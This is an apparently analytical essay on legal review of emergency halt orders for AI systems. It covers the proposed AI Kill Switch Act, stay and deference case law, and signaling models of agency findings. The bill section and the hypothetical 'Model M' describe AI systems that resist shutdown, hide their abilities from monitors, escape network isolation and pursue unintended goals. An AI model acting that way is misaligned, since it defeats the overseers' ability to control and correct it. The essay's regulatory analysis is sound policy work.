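If a wrongful halt costs $10 million a day and waiting when a halt is warranted costs $190 million a day, halting before the hearing has the lower expected cost when the probability that the halt is warranted is above 10/200, or 5 percent. At 5 percent, each choice costs an average of $9.5 million a day. At 10 percent, waiting costs an average of $19 million a day and halting costs $9 million.

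If a regulator faced many cases at the 5 percent threshold and halted every time, it would stop a safe system in 19 cases out of 20. Each halt would still have been reasonable when the regulator ordered it. A reviewing body should therefore look at what the regulator knew at the time, and should not treat a false alarm as proof of a bad decision. The reviewing body can do this only if the regulator kept a record of what it knew.

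The formula is very sensitive to *H*, the number that regulators know least about. If someone estimates the daily harm at $9.99 billion, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent, so anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any halt. A regulator that relies on an extreme harm should explain how the particular system could cause it and how likely that is.

The calculation also assumes that the hearing takes equally long whether it comes before or after the halt. But a regulator that has already stopped the system has less reason to hurry. Suppose a hearing before the halt would take 3 days and one after it would take 30. With the same daily costs, the threshold rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent. Skipping the hearing beforehand is therefore much easier to justify if the regulator promises a fast one afterwards.

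A less intrusive measure also changes the answer. If the developer can switch on a filter that cuts the daily harm from $190 million to $40 million while the regulator hears its case, a full halt is worth its additional cost only above 20 percent. CFIUS took a similar intermediate step with Ralls, restricting access and construction while it considered whether to recommend blocking the purchase.

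The formula also gives a dollar lost by the developer the same weight as a dollar lost by a hospital or the public, although the developer may have chosen the risk and the hospital did not. It leaves out the benefit of what the regulator might learn at a hearing, and how developers would react to the rule. A developer that expected an instant halt after every worrying result would have a reason to test less.

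### Emergency powers in other fields

US law already has several ways to stop dangerous activities quickly. Three of them appear below with the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

| Power | Who can order the halt | When the company can respond | How long the halt can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational safety law, 29 U.S.C. 662 | A federal district court, if the Secretary of Labor petitions it | Normally before the court rules; an order without notice lasts at most five days | Until the enforcement case ends |
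| Clean Air Act, section 303 | The environmental regulator, if going to court first is not practicable | After the order | Up to 60 days, or longer if the regulator sues within that time |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, 10 CFR 2.202 | The Commission | After an immediately effective order, at a hearing the company can demand | Until the Commission or its hearing officers change it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After the order, by petition within 48 hours | No limit |

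Occupational safety law relies on a judge from the start. As Perez notes, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can only inform the employer and the workers and recommend that the Secretary go to court. This protects companies well, but it may be too slow for an AI system that can do serious damage within an hour. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to seek an order, workers in danger can also ask a court to compel one. The other three powers in the table have no comparable provision.

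Under the Clean Air Act, the regulator normally has to sue. It can issue its own order when a lawsuit would take too long to protect people, but it must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. The order expires after 60 days unless the regulator sues within that period. If it does, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

The nuclear rules give the regulator more freedom. The Commission can make an order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that a violation was willful, and it must state its reasons. The company can demand a full hearing and separately ask for an early ruling on whether the order should have taken effect at once. To make that ruling, the hearing officers check whether the Commission had adequate evidence or acted on suspicion or error. The order stays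 in force while they decide.

A nuclear regulator issues such orders to companies it has licensed and whose plants it inspects regularly. No US agency has comparable knowledge of AI developers, so the nuclear model would let an AI regulator exercise a lot of power on relatively little evidence. The Clean Air Act seems a better starting point, because the agency can act at once but has to persuade a judge to continue the halt. Sixty days may still be too long, since a developer could lose much of a product's commercial life before the agency had to justify the halt in court.

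### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the developer.

There are four kinds of covered incident. In the first three, a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through behavior its developer or operator did not intend. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during structured testing do not count.

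Under this trigger, the Secretary could not act on a prediction alone. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The trigger could also cover minor incidents, because AI systems often pursue unintended goals in minor ways and the general definition of loss of control has no minimum level of harm. The main safeguard against an excessive response is the requirement that the Secretary's action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

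The exclusion for testing creates another gap. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill therefore might not have covered the incident its sponsors were responding to, and it would probably exclude many training runs too.

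Once the Secretary issued an order, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The developer must comply as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
2. Within 48 hours of the order, the developer may ask the Secretary to reconsider. The request does not suspend the order.
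3. The Secretary has five days from the request to rule. If the Secretary does nothing, the law treats the silence as a refusal.
4. Within 60 days of the order, the developer may ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

A developer that used the full 48 hours might therefore wait a week and receive no answer. The Secretary would have to report to Congress the incident and the determination behind the order, but the bill does not expressly require reasons in the order or in a refusal to reconsider it. The developer would have 60 days from the original order to go to court, and about 53 would remain after the Secretary's deadline. It could go sooner because the bill does not require reconsideration before court review, but the court would have no deadline.

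The bill gives developers more protection against fines than against shutdowns. The Secretary must give a developer reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining it up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, but can order it to shut down its product without either. For a company that barely meets the bill's revenue test of $500 million a year from the technology, the maximum daily fine is nearly 15 times the daily average of that revenue. Such a company could hardly risk disobeying an order it considered unlawful while waiting for a court to rule.

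*Hesai* could fill part of this gap. The statute in that case also did not mention a prior hearing, and the D.C. Circuit, which would review orders under the bill, drew the requirement from the Constitution. If an AI system was still attacking networks, the Secretary could easily show why a hearing had to wait. That would be harder if the incident had ended a week earlier and the developer had already restricted the model. The bill requires a finding that an incident has occurred, but that finding alone does not show that there is no time for the developer to reply. A careful Secretary would add an express finding on why even a day's notice was too dangerous.

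The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming work. It also provides no way to ask for the order's removal after the first 48 hours, even if the developer has fixed the problem by then. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. On November 26 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

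### Expiry and renewal

Perez proposes short emergency orders that state reasons and continue only on "a fresh showing of necessity." The developer and others affected could get prompt review. Perez considers the review procedure in H.R. 9917 the kind needed, but criticizes the bill for allowing open-ended orders and for requiring a completed incident first. The bill's orders also would not reach the companies that supply computing power or connect agents to their tools. Perez would allow orders against those companies to prevent serious, imminent harm.

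When a halt order has an expiry date, the authority must justify each extension, whereas an open-ended order stays in place until the developer persuades someone to lift it. An expiry date matters most when the first decision was rushed. The authority can act on incomplete evidence on the first day, but it cannot keep citing lack of time as a reason for not learning more.

The phrase "fresh showing" is ambiguous, but it is better read as requiring the authority to show that the danger still exists. A halted model causes no new incidents, so a successful halt may remove the most obvious source of new evidence. If renewal required a new incident, the authority would have to let a dangerous system restart because the halt had worked. The regulator in the Model M case could instead test the saved weights again in isolation and check whether the developer had repaired the connection to the internet.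 If the isolation now passed all five checks, the regulator would no longer have its main reason for calling the danger imminent.

Automatic expiry carries two serious risks. An authority that misses a deadline might release a dangerous system by accident, and repeated renewals could become routine, with officials copying the previous order and changing the date. The Clean Air Act reduces the first risk by extending an order automatically once the regulator goes to court. The second *Kadi* judgment suggests that routine renewal could be made less likely by requiring the authority to disclose its current evidence and hear the developer before every extension. This has little downside, because the system is already off and the authority can no longer argue that there is no time for a hearing.

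Perez does not propose a specific period. A few weeks would allow new tests and a written reply in most cases, while a few days would probably force the authority to renew the order before it had learned anything.

### How a court decides on a stay

A developer that believes a halt is unlawful will usually want the system running again before the court finally decides the case, so it can ask for a stay. If the court grants one, the system runs while the judges hear the arguments, and any further halt comes after the hearing instead of before it.

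The U.S. Supreme Court set out the usual American test for a stay in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). A court considers whether the developer has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. When the government is the opposing party, the last two merge, because the government is supposed to represent the public. Courts use a very similar test for preliminary injunctions. Perez notes that the Supreme Court has rejected a "possibility" of irreparable harm as too lenient a standard for those injunctions.

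Suppose Model M's developer asked for a stay of the 30-day halt. It could argue that an eight-hour limit for each attack was unrealistic, but the regulator had explained that choice, so the developer would struggle to make a strong showing. The halt would also do it limited harm, since it could keep the saved weights and continue training later. The regulator's tests and the failed isolation checks, meanwhile, indicated a real risk to others. A court would probably refuse the stay. A company that had to withdraw its only product would have a stronger argument about harm, because its customers might never return.

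Lost income alone is often not enough to show irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit has traditionally been reluctant to treat a financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. This is harsh on a company that cannot later recover damages from the government, and judges have disagreed about how much weight to give that problem. When Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to stay a supply-chain designation in 2026, it presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the government was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. The court denied the emergency motion on April 8, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

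European courts weigh similar considerations. Challenging an EU measure does not automatically suspend it. To get a suspension, the company has to show an arguable case and an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm, and the judge then balances the interests on both sides. As in Washington, financial loss is rarely enough unless it threatens the company's survival. English judges ask whether there is a serious issue to decide and which temporary arrangement would do less damage, and they give considerable weight to the public interest in enforcing a regulator's order.

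A court can suspend only part of an order, for instance by letting hospitals keep using a model while everyone else loses access, or it can let a system restart with a filter in place. It can also refuse a stay and hear the whole case within weeks, as Anthropic had proposed as an alternative to a stay. For a developer with enough money to survive the wait, an early judgment may be more useful than a stay because it settles whether the authority can impose the same halt again on the same evidence.

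## How express findings change the deference a reviewer gives

A court that reviews a halt order in full defers more to some parts of it than to others. Judges decide for themselves what the statute means, but they may accept the regulator's view of what an ambiguous test result shows. Express findings help a regulator most on technical and predictive questions, which judges find hard to answer alone, and least on legal authority, because findings cannot give a regulator a power that the legislature withheld.

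### The parts of a halt order

American courts ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious," words that cover many kinds of fault. The law professor Louis Virelli (2014) proposes splitting this test into narrower questions about how the agency built its record, gave its reasons, took in outside views and reasoned from the evidence. Courts would adjust their deference for each question. The table divides a halt order similarly, using the invented 30-day halt of Model M's training as its example.

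| What the court examines | The question for Model M | Usual deference |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Does "imminent" include a risk that might take weeks to cause harm? | Little or none |
| Primary facts | Did the model succeed in 14 of 40 attempts? | Considerable in the US; EU courts check accuracy more closely |
| Predictions | Would the model attack real networks if training continued? | Often the most, if the regulator explains how it got from the evidence to the prediction |
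| The balance struck | Did the danger justify a 30-day halt instead of closer monitoring? | Considerable in the US; less in Europe, where courts often ask whether the halt was necessary |
| Procedure | Did the developer have a fair chance to answer the test results? | Little |

Whether a 35 percent success rate amounts to a "serious risk" depends on the meaning of "serious," on a prediction about real attacks, and on how much risk the public should bear. Courts defer more on technical questions, so the regulator will tend to call this question technical and the developer will tend to call it legal. If the regulator makes a separate finding on each of these parts, the court can see which kind of judgment the regulator is asking it to accept.

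### Legal authority in the United States

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, US courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about herring boats whose owners had to pay for government-approved observers. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide legal questions for themselves, even when the statute is ambiguous and the subject technical. It noted that the act does require judges to defer to agencies on fact-finding and policy.

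Written reasons can still influence how a court reads the law. Under a 1944 precedent that *Loper Bright* preserved, the weight a court gives an agency's interpretation depends partly on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. The Court added that an interpretation may be especially informative if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. The regulator in the Model M case could explain that, because half of the successful attacks took less than 40 minutes, waiting until an attack begins would be too late. That might persuade a judge to read "imminent" broadly, but the judge would not have to.

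A statute can also give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate." The court then decides how far the discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, judges would probably decide for themselves what counts as "structured testing," which the bill excludes, but defer to the Secretary of Homeland Security on much of what happened during the test.

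Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must settle these questions of authority before they examine an agency's reasons. This sequence matters for AI because a regulator that stretches an old product-safety law to cover a training run could lose on authority, however well it documents the danger.

### Facts, predictions and policy in the United States

The leading American case on how closely courts examine an agency's reasons concerns a rule on airbags and seatbelts. In 1977 the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 percent of cars. By 1981, however, they planned to install automatic belts in about 99 percent, and most of those belts were easy to detach permanently. NHTSA withdrew the requirement, which would have cost about $1 billion, because it could no longer predict that belt use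 would rise by even five percentage points.

The Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice Byron White (1983) wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." The agency acts arbitrarily if it considers factors Congress did not want it to consider, overlooks an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be the product of expertise. But a court may not replace the agency's judgment with its own.

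The Court did defer to NHTSA on a technical dispute. Surveys had found that people with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as people with manual ones. NHTSA doubted that this would hold for all drivers, because the cars in the surveys would not start with the belt unfastened and their buyers were unusual. An AI regulator that explained why a laboratory test did or did not predict behavior in real networks could likewise expect a US court to defer to its view.

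NHTSA lost because its decision did not discuss requiring airbags alone at all, which it could have done if detachable belts were the problem. All nine justices thought it had to explain why it didn't choose that option. White said that agencies need not discuss every conceivable alternative, but airbags were already one of the two ways to comply with the existing rule. A regulator would be in a similar position if its statute let it either halt a model or restrict the model's internet access, and it ordered a halt without discussing the restriction.

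Five justices also rejected NHTSA's reasoning on the belts themselves. NHTSA had not considered that people who seldom bother to fasten a belt might also not bother to detach an automatic one. To rely on "substantial uncertainty," the agency had to explain what the available evidence showed and, generally, why it was acting before looking for more. Most halt orders will also rest on incomplete evidence, and *State Farm* allows this if the regulator explains why waiting would be worse.

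Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought NHTSA's explanation of the belts was adequate, though "by no means a model." Rehnquist also considered a change of administration a legitimate reason for an agency to reappraise a policy, in a passage that Pierce (2026) discusses. The justices split five to four even though they had read the same explanation and applied the same test. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, after the case went back, the Secretary of Transportation adopted a new rule requiring automatic protection in all new cars after a phase-in starting in September 1986.

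American courts can be even more deferential about predictions. *Baltimore Gas & Electric* (1983), decided the same month, concerned the long-term storage of nuclear waste. The Supreme Court said that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its area of expertise. A prediction about what an untested AI model will do seems to fit that description, although no AI regulator has had decades to build expertise, as the nuclear regulator had.

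### Reasons that are not the real reasons

In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) deferred to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's judgment on the evidence but rejected his decision because his stated reason was not genuine. Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship. The experts at the Census Bureau preferred to use existing government records, which would have meant estimating the citizenship of 35 million people. Adding the question would have reduced that number to 13.8 million, but the Bureau predicted that it would also cut the response rate of noncitizen households by 5.1 percent.

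The Bureau was confident it could build an accurate model for its estimates, but the model did not exist when Ross had to decide. The Court held that Ross could reject the Bureau's advice because he had considered the evidence and given reasons, and Congress had left the choice between reasonable options to him. On this reasoning, the head of an AI regulator could halt a model, or refuse to halt it, against the advice of the regulator's technical staff, as long as the decision addressed that advice.

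Ross's only stated reason for the citizenship question was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that he had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, and contained no sign that voting rights were his purpose. Commerce officials approached other agencies to find one that would request the data, and later contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting it. The Court concluded that the reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back, but did not hold that such a question would be unlawful.

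An official may have political motives as well as a genuine stated reason, and the Court said that such motives alone do not invalidate a decision. Judges also normally look only at the official record. They saw more in the census case because Ross filed an extra memo that revealed earlier discussions, after which the government agreed to add over 12,000 pages. The Court said that such an extensive record was rare and should remain so. Many contrived findings will therefore probably go undetected unless officials contradict them in public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had done this when they designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

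### The European Union

EU law connects deference to procedure more directly. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The exemption was available only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The European Commission relied on a group of experts and decided that the microscope did not qualify.

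The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needed discretion to make complex technical judgments. But according to the summary on Lexploria, this discretion made procedural guarantees fundamentally important. The Commission had to examine all relevant aspects carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The Court held the Commission's decision invalid because the experts lacked the necessary specialist knowledge, the university had no chance to explain its position to them, and the reasons were inadequate.

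Under this approach, the regulator must earn deference by following a careful procedure, which includes making adequate findings. Although they could not easily compare two microscopes, the judges could ask whether the experts knew the field. A court reviewing the Model M order could likewise ask whether the people who ran the tests understood network security, without repeating the tests.

In *Tetra Laval* (2005), case C-12/03 P, the Commission had blocked a merger between the leading maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles because it predicted that the merged company would use its power over cartons to dominate the market for those machines. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It said that judges must respect the Commission's discretion in economic matters but must still check that its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and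 that it can support the conclusion. It added that predictions need particular care because the chain from cause to effect may be hard to make out.

The court in *Tetra Laval* treated the difficulty of a prediction as a reason to demand better evidence, whereas the court in *Baltimore Gas* treated it as a reason to defer. A halt order may depend on a chain of four steps: the model has a dangerous skill, it gets past its safeguards, it reaches a real target, and nobody stops it in time. If each step has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is only about 24 percent. That may still justify a halt if the harm would be severe, but a regulator that made a finding on each step would show the court how much the conclusion depends on the weakest one.

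The Commission had also refused to consider the carton maker's promises about its future conduct, and the EU courts held that it should have taken them into account. An AI developer could cite this ruling if it offered to limit a model and the regulator dismissed the offer without assessing it.

### The United Kingdom and Strasbourg

English courts usually ask whether a reasonable authority could have made the decision. If the decision interferes with a right under the European Convention on Human Rights, they also ask whether it was proportionate. The Convention protects companies' property, so a developer could often challenge a halt order as disproportionate. Three cases help show how much the authority's own reasoning counts when a court assesses proportionality.

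In *Denbigh High School* (2006), a pupil challenged her school's refusal to let her wear a jilbab, a long, loose garment, instead of the uniform. The Court of Appeal ruled against the school for not working through the human-rights questions properly. The House of Lords reversed that ruling, holding that the court had to decide whether the outcome violated the pupil's rights, whatever the quality of the school's reasoning. But Lord Bingham accepted that a decision is harder to challenge if the authority has conscientiously considered the rights involved.

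In *Belfast City Council v Miss Behavin' Ltd* (2007), the council refused to license a sex shop without considering the owner's rights to free expression and property, but it still won. Lady Hale explained that a court would find it hard to overturn a balance the council had expressly struck. Where the council had not struck one, the court had to do so itself, while still giving weight to the council's local knowledge.

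A missing finding therefore has different consequences in US and English courts. Suppose the Model M regulator had written nothing about closer monitoring. Under *Chenery* and *State Farm*, a US court would probably send the order back without deciding whether monitoring was enough. An English court applying the Convention could decide that question itself and might uphold the order, though it would give the regulator less deference. The English approach avoids making the regulator repeat its decision when the halt is plainly justified, but it requires a judge to make a technical judgment that the regulator never made.

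In *Bank Mellat (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held a Treasury order unlawful by five votes to four, even though the Treasury had given reasons for it. The order barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear program. The court accepted that ministers deserve wide discretion on national security, but it still asked whether the aim was important enough, whether the measure was rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the measure struck a fair balance. The order failed because the risk the Treasury described applied to Iranian banks with international business generally, and the Treasury could not justify singling out this one.

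A developer could make the same argument if a regulator halted its model over an ability that its competitors' models also had. The regulator might have a good answer, such as the developer's weaker security. But reasons that describe only the general danger would equally support halting every similar model.

The European Court of Human Rights also considers how carefully national institutions reached a decision. *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013) concerned a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight, giving considerable weight to how closely Parliament and the British courts had examined it. The dissenting judges objected that careful debate does not guarantee a result compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

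This reasoning would justify more deference to an AI statute that a legislature had debated for months than to an order that a regulator wrote in an afternoon. It would also justify little deference to a regulator that relied on an old statute, because the legislature would not have considered AI when it passed that statute.

### The argument for deference, premise by premise

Behind much of this case law is a simple argument:

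1. The decision-maker knows more than the court about the danger.
2. Its findings show that it used this knowledge.
3. The court may therefore rely on its decision.

For AI, the first premise is often only partly true, because the developer usually knows more than the regulator or the court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that during Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US military, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's proposed limits came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes." The court also noted, however, that Anthropic could not directly see how the military used its model. The developer may know most about the model, while the government knows most about how it uses the model or who might attack it. A court should therefore ask who knows more about the point in dispute. The regulator in the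 Model M case had a fair claim to deference on the success rate because it had run its own test. Its claim would have been weaker if it had only reinterpreted the developer's results.

The second premise depends on what the findings contain. A regulator can write boilerplate without opening the test file, but it could hardly report 14 successes in 40 attempts unless someone had run the tests or invented the results. A regulator that misreports a result risks being caught, because the developer has the model and can repeat the test. Still, specific findings do not show that the evidence came before the decision, since officials may decide first and test later. The dates on test logs and internal drafts can therefore matter as much as the final text.

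Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not always follow. A security expert may be much better than a judge at estimating how often a model can break into a network, but no better at deciding how much risk justifies cutting off a hospital. The regulator may also still be very uncertain after using everything it knows. Nobody has long experience of how the most capable models behave, so the regulator's prediction may be only slightly better than an informed guess.

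A court may also defer because the legislature gave the choice to this official, regardless of whether the official knows more than others. In the census case, the Supreme Court upheld Ross's judgment on the evidence over that of people who knew more about surveys, because Congress had authorized him to choose. When a court defers for this reason, findings show that the responsible official faced the choice and made it, though they may not make the choice more likely to be right. The court should still examine the underlying facts, since legal authority to weigh a risk does not make a person better at measuring it.

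### What findings add to the odds

An invented example can show how much the mere presence of reasoned findings should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose that half of all halt orders are sound, and that reasoned findings accompany 80 percent of the sound orders and 30 percent of the unsound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives

P(sound | findings) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

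In a group of 200 orders, 100 would be sound, and 80 of those would have reasoned findings. Of the 100 unsound orders, 30 would also have them. An order with reasoned findings would therefore have a 73 percent chance of being sound (80 of 110). If boilerplate findings accompany 95 percent of both sound and unsound orders, seeing them leaves the probability that an order is sound at 50 percent.

The lack of reasoned findings is also evidence that an order is unsound, since only 20 of the 90 orders without them (22 percent) are sound. But a court that upheld every order with reasoned findings and quashed all the rest would still make 50 mistakes in 200 cases, by upholding 30 unsound orders and quashing 20 sound ones. A court should give an order more weight when it has reasoned findings, but still read them.

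The result depends heavily on three things:

- **The starting probability.** If only 20 percent of orders are sound, perhaps because the authority has a public quarrel with the developer, reasoned findings raise the figure to just 40 percent.
- **How easily an unsound order can get good findings.** If skilled drafters can supply them for 70 percent of unsound orders, the 73 percent falls to 53 percent.
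- **How urgent the order was.** Suppose that haste halves both rates, so that reasoned findings accompany 40 percent of sound orders and 15 percent of unsound ones. An order that has them is still 73 percent likely to be sound, but one without them now has a 41 percent chance instead of 22 percent. A court should hold thin findings against an emergency order less than against one that took months.

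Independent checking can give a reviewer more evidence that an order is sound than better drafting can. Suppose an outside laboratory confirms the regulator's main test result for 90 percent of sound orders and 20 percent of unsound ones, whether or not the orders include reasoned findings. Of the 110 orders with findings, it would confirm 72 sound ones and 6 unsound ones, so a confirmed order would be about 92 percent likely to be sound. Nobody has measured these rates for AI halts, because there have been so few.

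### Costly findings as a signal

The example assumes that reasoned findings are more common in sound orders. In *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, the law professor Matthew Stephenson (2006) suggests why this might be so, even if judges understand nothing in the findings. "Hard look" review is the American practice of closely examining an agency's evidence and reasons. Stephenson argues that good findings take time, money and staff that the agency could have used elsewhere, so an agency that produces them probably believes its decision will do a lot of good.

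The model works only if decisions that are worth more to the agency are, on average, also worth more to the court, and if the court can roughly estimate how much effort went into the record. The agency and the court can still disagree about how large a benefit justifies regulation.

In Stephenson's example, OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, is considering a limit on a pollutant. The court knows only that the limit would save between 0 and 20 lives a year, with every number equally likely. OSHA knows the true number. It considers the limit worthwhile if it saves at least 12 lives a year, while the court would want at least 18.

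If OSHA adopts the limit with no supporting record, the court can infer that the limit will save between 12 and 20 lives. The average is 16, so the court strikes it down. Now suppose OSHA puts as much effort into a record as it would into saving four lives. OSHA would not do this unless the limit saved at least 16. The court's estimate rises to 18, the average of 16 and 20, and it upholds the limit without understanding any of the record.

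If the court's standard is closer to the agency's, the agency may not need an elaborate record. Suppose OSHA would act to save as few as 6 lives and the court would require 12. When OSHA acts, the court can infer that the number is between 6 and 20. The average is 13, which meets the court's standard. The model therefore predicts that skeptical courts will ask for much more of a record than sympathetic ones, even if both say they are applying the same test.

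An AI regulator has few skilled evaluators, so spending a month testing Model M takes them away from other systems. But polished writing is becoming a poor measure of effort, because a language model can draft a long, well-organized decision in minutes. Stephenson predicts that an agency that gets better at producing records will benefit only until judges notice and raise their expectations. Judges who want a signal of effort would then have to look for work that still takes a lot of effort, such as new tests, replication by an outside laboratory, or detailed answers to the developer's experts.

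Emergency halts fit the model less well. Stephenson assumes that preparing the record does not change the value of the decision, but acknowledges in a footnote that this can fail when a good record takes time and the benefit depends on speed. A regulator may do the most good by stopping a dangerous AI model within an hour, when it has had little time to prepare a record. This is another reason not to ask for a full record until the order is up for renewal.

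The model also works poorly if the authority wants the halt for a reason that the court should ignore, such as punishing a critic, since an angry minister may also spend a great deal on a record. Stephenson replies that a record still works as a signal as long as the authority also cares about the real danger. In another example, the limit again saves between 0 and 20 lives, but it also brings OSHA a political benefit that the agency values at between 0 and 20 lives. OSHA needs a combined benefit of 10 before it acts, and the court, which cares only about lives, requires 15. Stephenson calculates that a record costing the equivalent of 10 lives would raise the court's estimate of the lives saved to exactly 15.

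That figure is too high if the two benefits vary independently. The court would know only that they add up to at least 20, so the average number of lives saved would be about 13.3 and the limit would fail. To reach 15, OSHA would have to put effort equivalent to 15 lives into the record instead of 10. The signal still works in the direction Stephenson describes, but political motives weaken it more than the example suggests, and could weaken it further if the minister has little interest in safety.

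Stephenson argues that judges may respond to the effort behind an agency's record without thinking of it as a signal, which would explain why they do not usually give that effort as a reason for upholding a decision. He cites several opinions that praise the size of the record. In *Baltimore Gas*, for example, the Supreme Court called the "sheer volume" of the nuclear regulator's proceedings impressive.

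### Ritual words, good drafting and inexpert judges

Critics of hard-look review doubt that written reasons reveal how officials decide. Stephenson quotes the political scientist Martin Shapiro, who claimed that agencies mostly lie about their reasons and present guesses as scientific analysis. If that is right, a duty to make findings will lead agencies to hire more lawyers and write in standard phrases. Courts can discourage the crudest form of this, boilerplate findings, by giving them no weight.

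Skilled drafting is a harder problem, because a bad decision can come with findings that are specific and accurate but one-sided. The regulator might report the test in which Model M succeeded 14 times and omit three others in which it failed. A court could not detect this by reading the decision more closely. It would need the full record, including the omitted tests and any objections from the regulator's own staff. Deference should therefore depend on how complete the record is, as well as on the quality of the final document.

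Shapiro also argued that judges cannot take a hard look at material they do not understand. A US appeals court's 1991 decision on asbestos divided scholars on this point. The environmental regulator had banned asbestos products under a statute that required it to choose the least burdensome adequate measure. The court threw out the ban, partly because the agency had not properly considered alternatives, and criticized its methods for estimating costs and exposure. The law professor Thomas McGarity thought the judges lacked the expertise for such criticism and "almost certainly got it wrong." Cass Sunstein, also a law professor, agreed that they had made some errors but approved of their approach because it kept the agency from relying on unjustified assumptions.

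Judges are more likely to err when they choose between two methods of measuring a model's abilities than when they check whether the regulator considered a filter, answered the developer's contrary test, and did its arithmetic correctly. Those checks require little expertise, but even simple questions can become a heavy burden for the regulator. In 1992 another appeals court struck down OSHA's limits for 428 workplace substances because the agency had not explained the risk of each, even though the court accepted that OSHA lacked the resources to analyze them all in detail. An AI regulator that wanted to restrict dozens of similar models at once could also have to explain the risk of each one.

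A flexible standard also gives judges room to follow their own politics, as Keller argues in *Depoliticizing Judicial Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2009). The five-to-four split in *State Farm* at least shows how much room there is. Gersen and Vermeule, in *Thin Rationality Review*, criticize the demanding version of the test and argue that an agency need only have acted on reasons. Stephenson cites Richard Pierce among those who warned about the drawbacks of hard-look review, but Pierce defends a strong duty in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

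The studies that Stephenson cites do not establish how much an agency's chances in court improve when its findings are better. William Jordan's study from 2000 and Judge Patricia Wald's from 1994 suggest that US courts rarely send back a major regulation in a way that stops the agency from achieving its main goals. Neither study concerned AI, and both examined regulations that courts had sent back. They therefore did not compare well-reasoned decisions with poorly reasoned ones, and they could not count the rules that agencies never attempted.

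A simple comparison of reversal rates could also mislead. In Stephenson's model, agencies write their best records when they expect a hostile court, so the decisions most at risk of reversal might also have excellent findings. Stricter courts might not reverse more often, because agencies would drop their weaker proposals or defend them better. A more useful study would give judges the same halt order with different findings and compare how often they upheld it.

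## The 2026 judgment on the US designation of Anthropic

On August 27, 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the US government had acted unlawfully when it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told every federal agency to stop using its models. The case is only an indirect precedent for halt orders. The government barred federal agencies and military contractors from using Claude, but other customers kept their access. The government was also acting partly as a buyer, and a buyer, unlike a regulator that halts a model for everyone, can drop a product without proving that it is dangerous. As a district court decision, the ruling also does not bind other courts.

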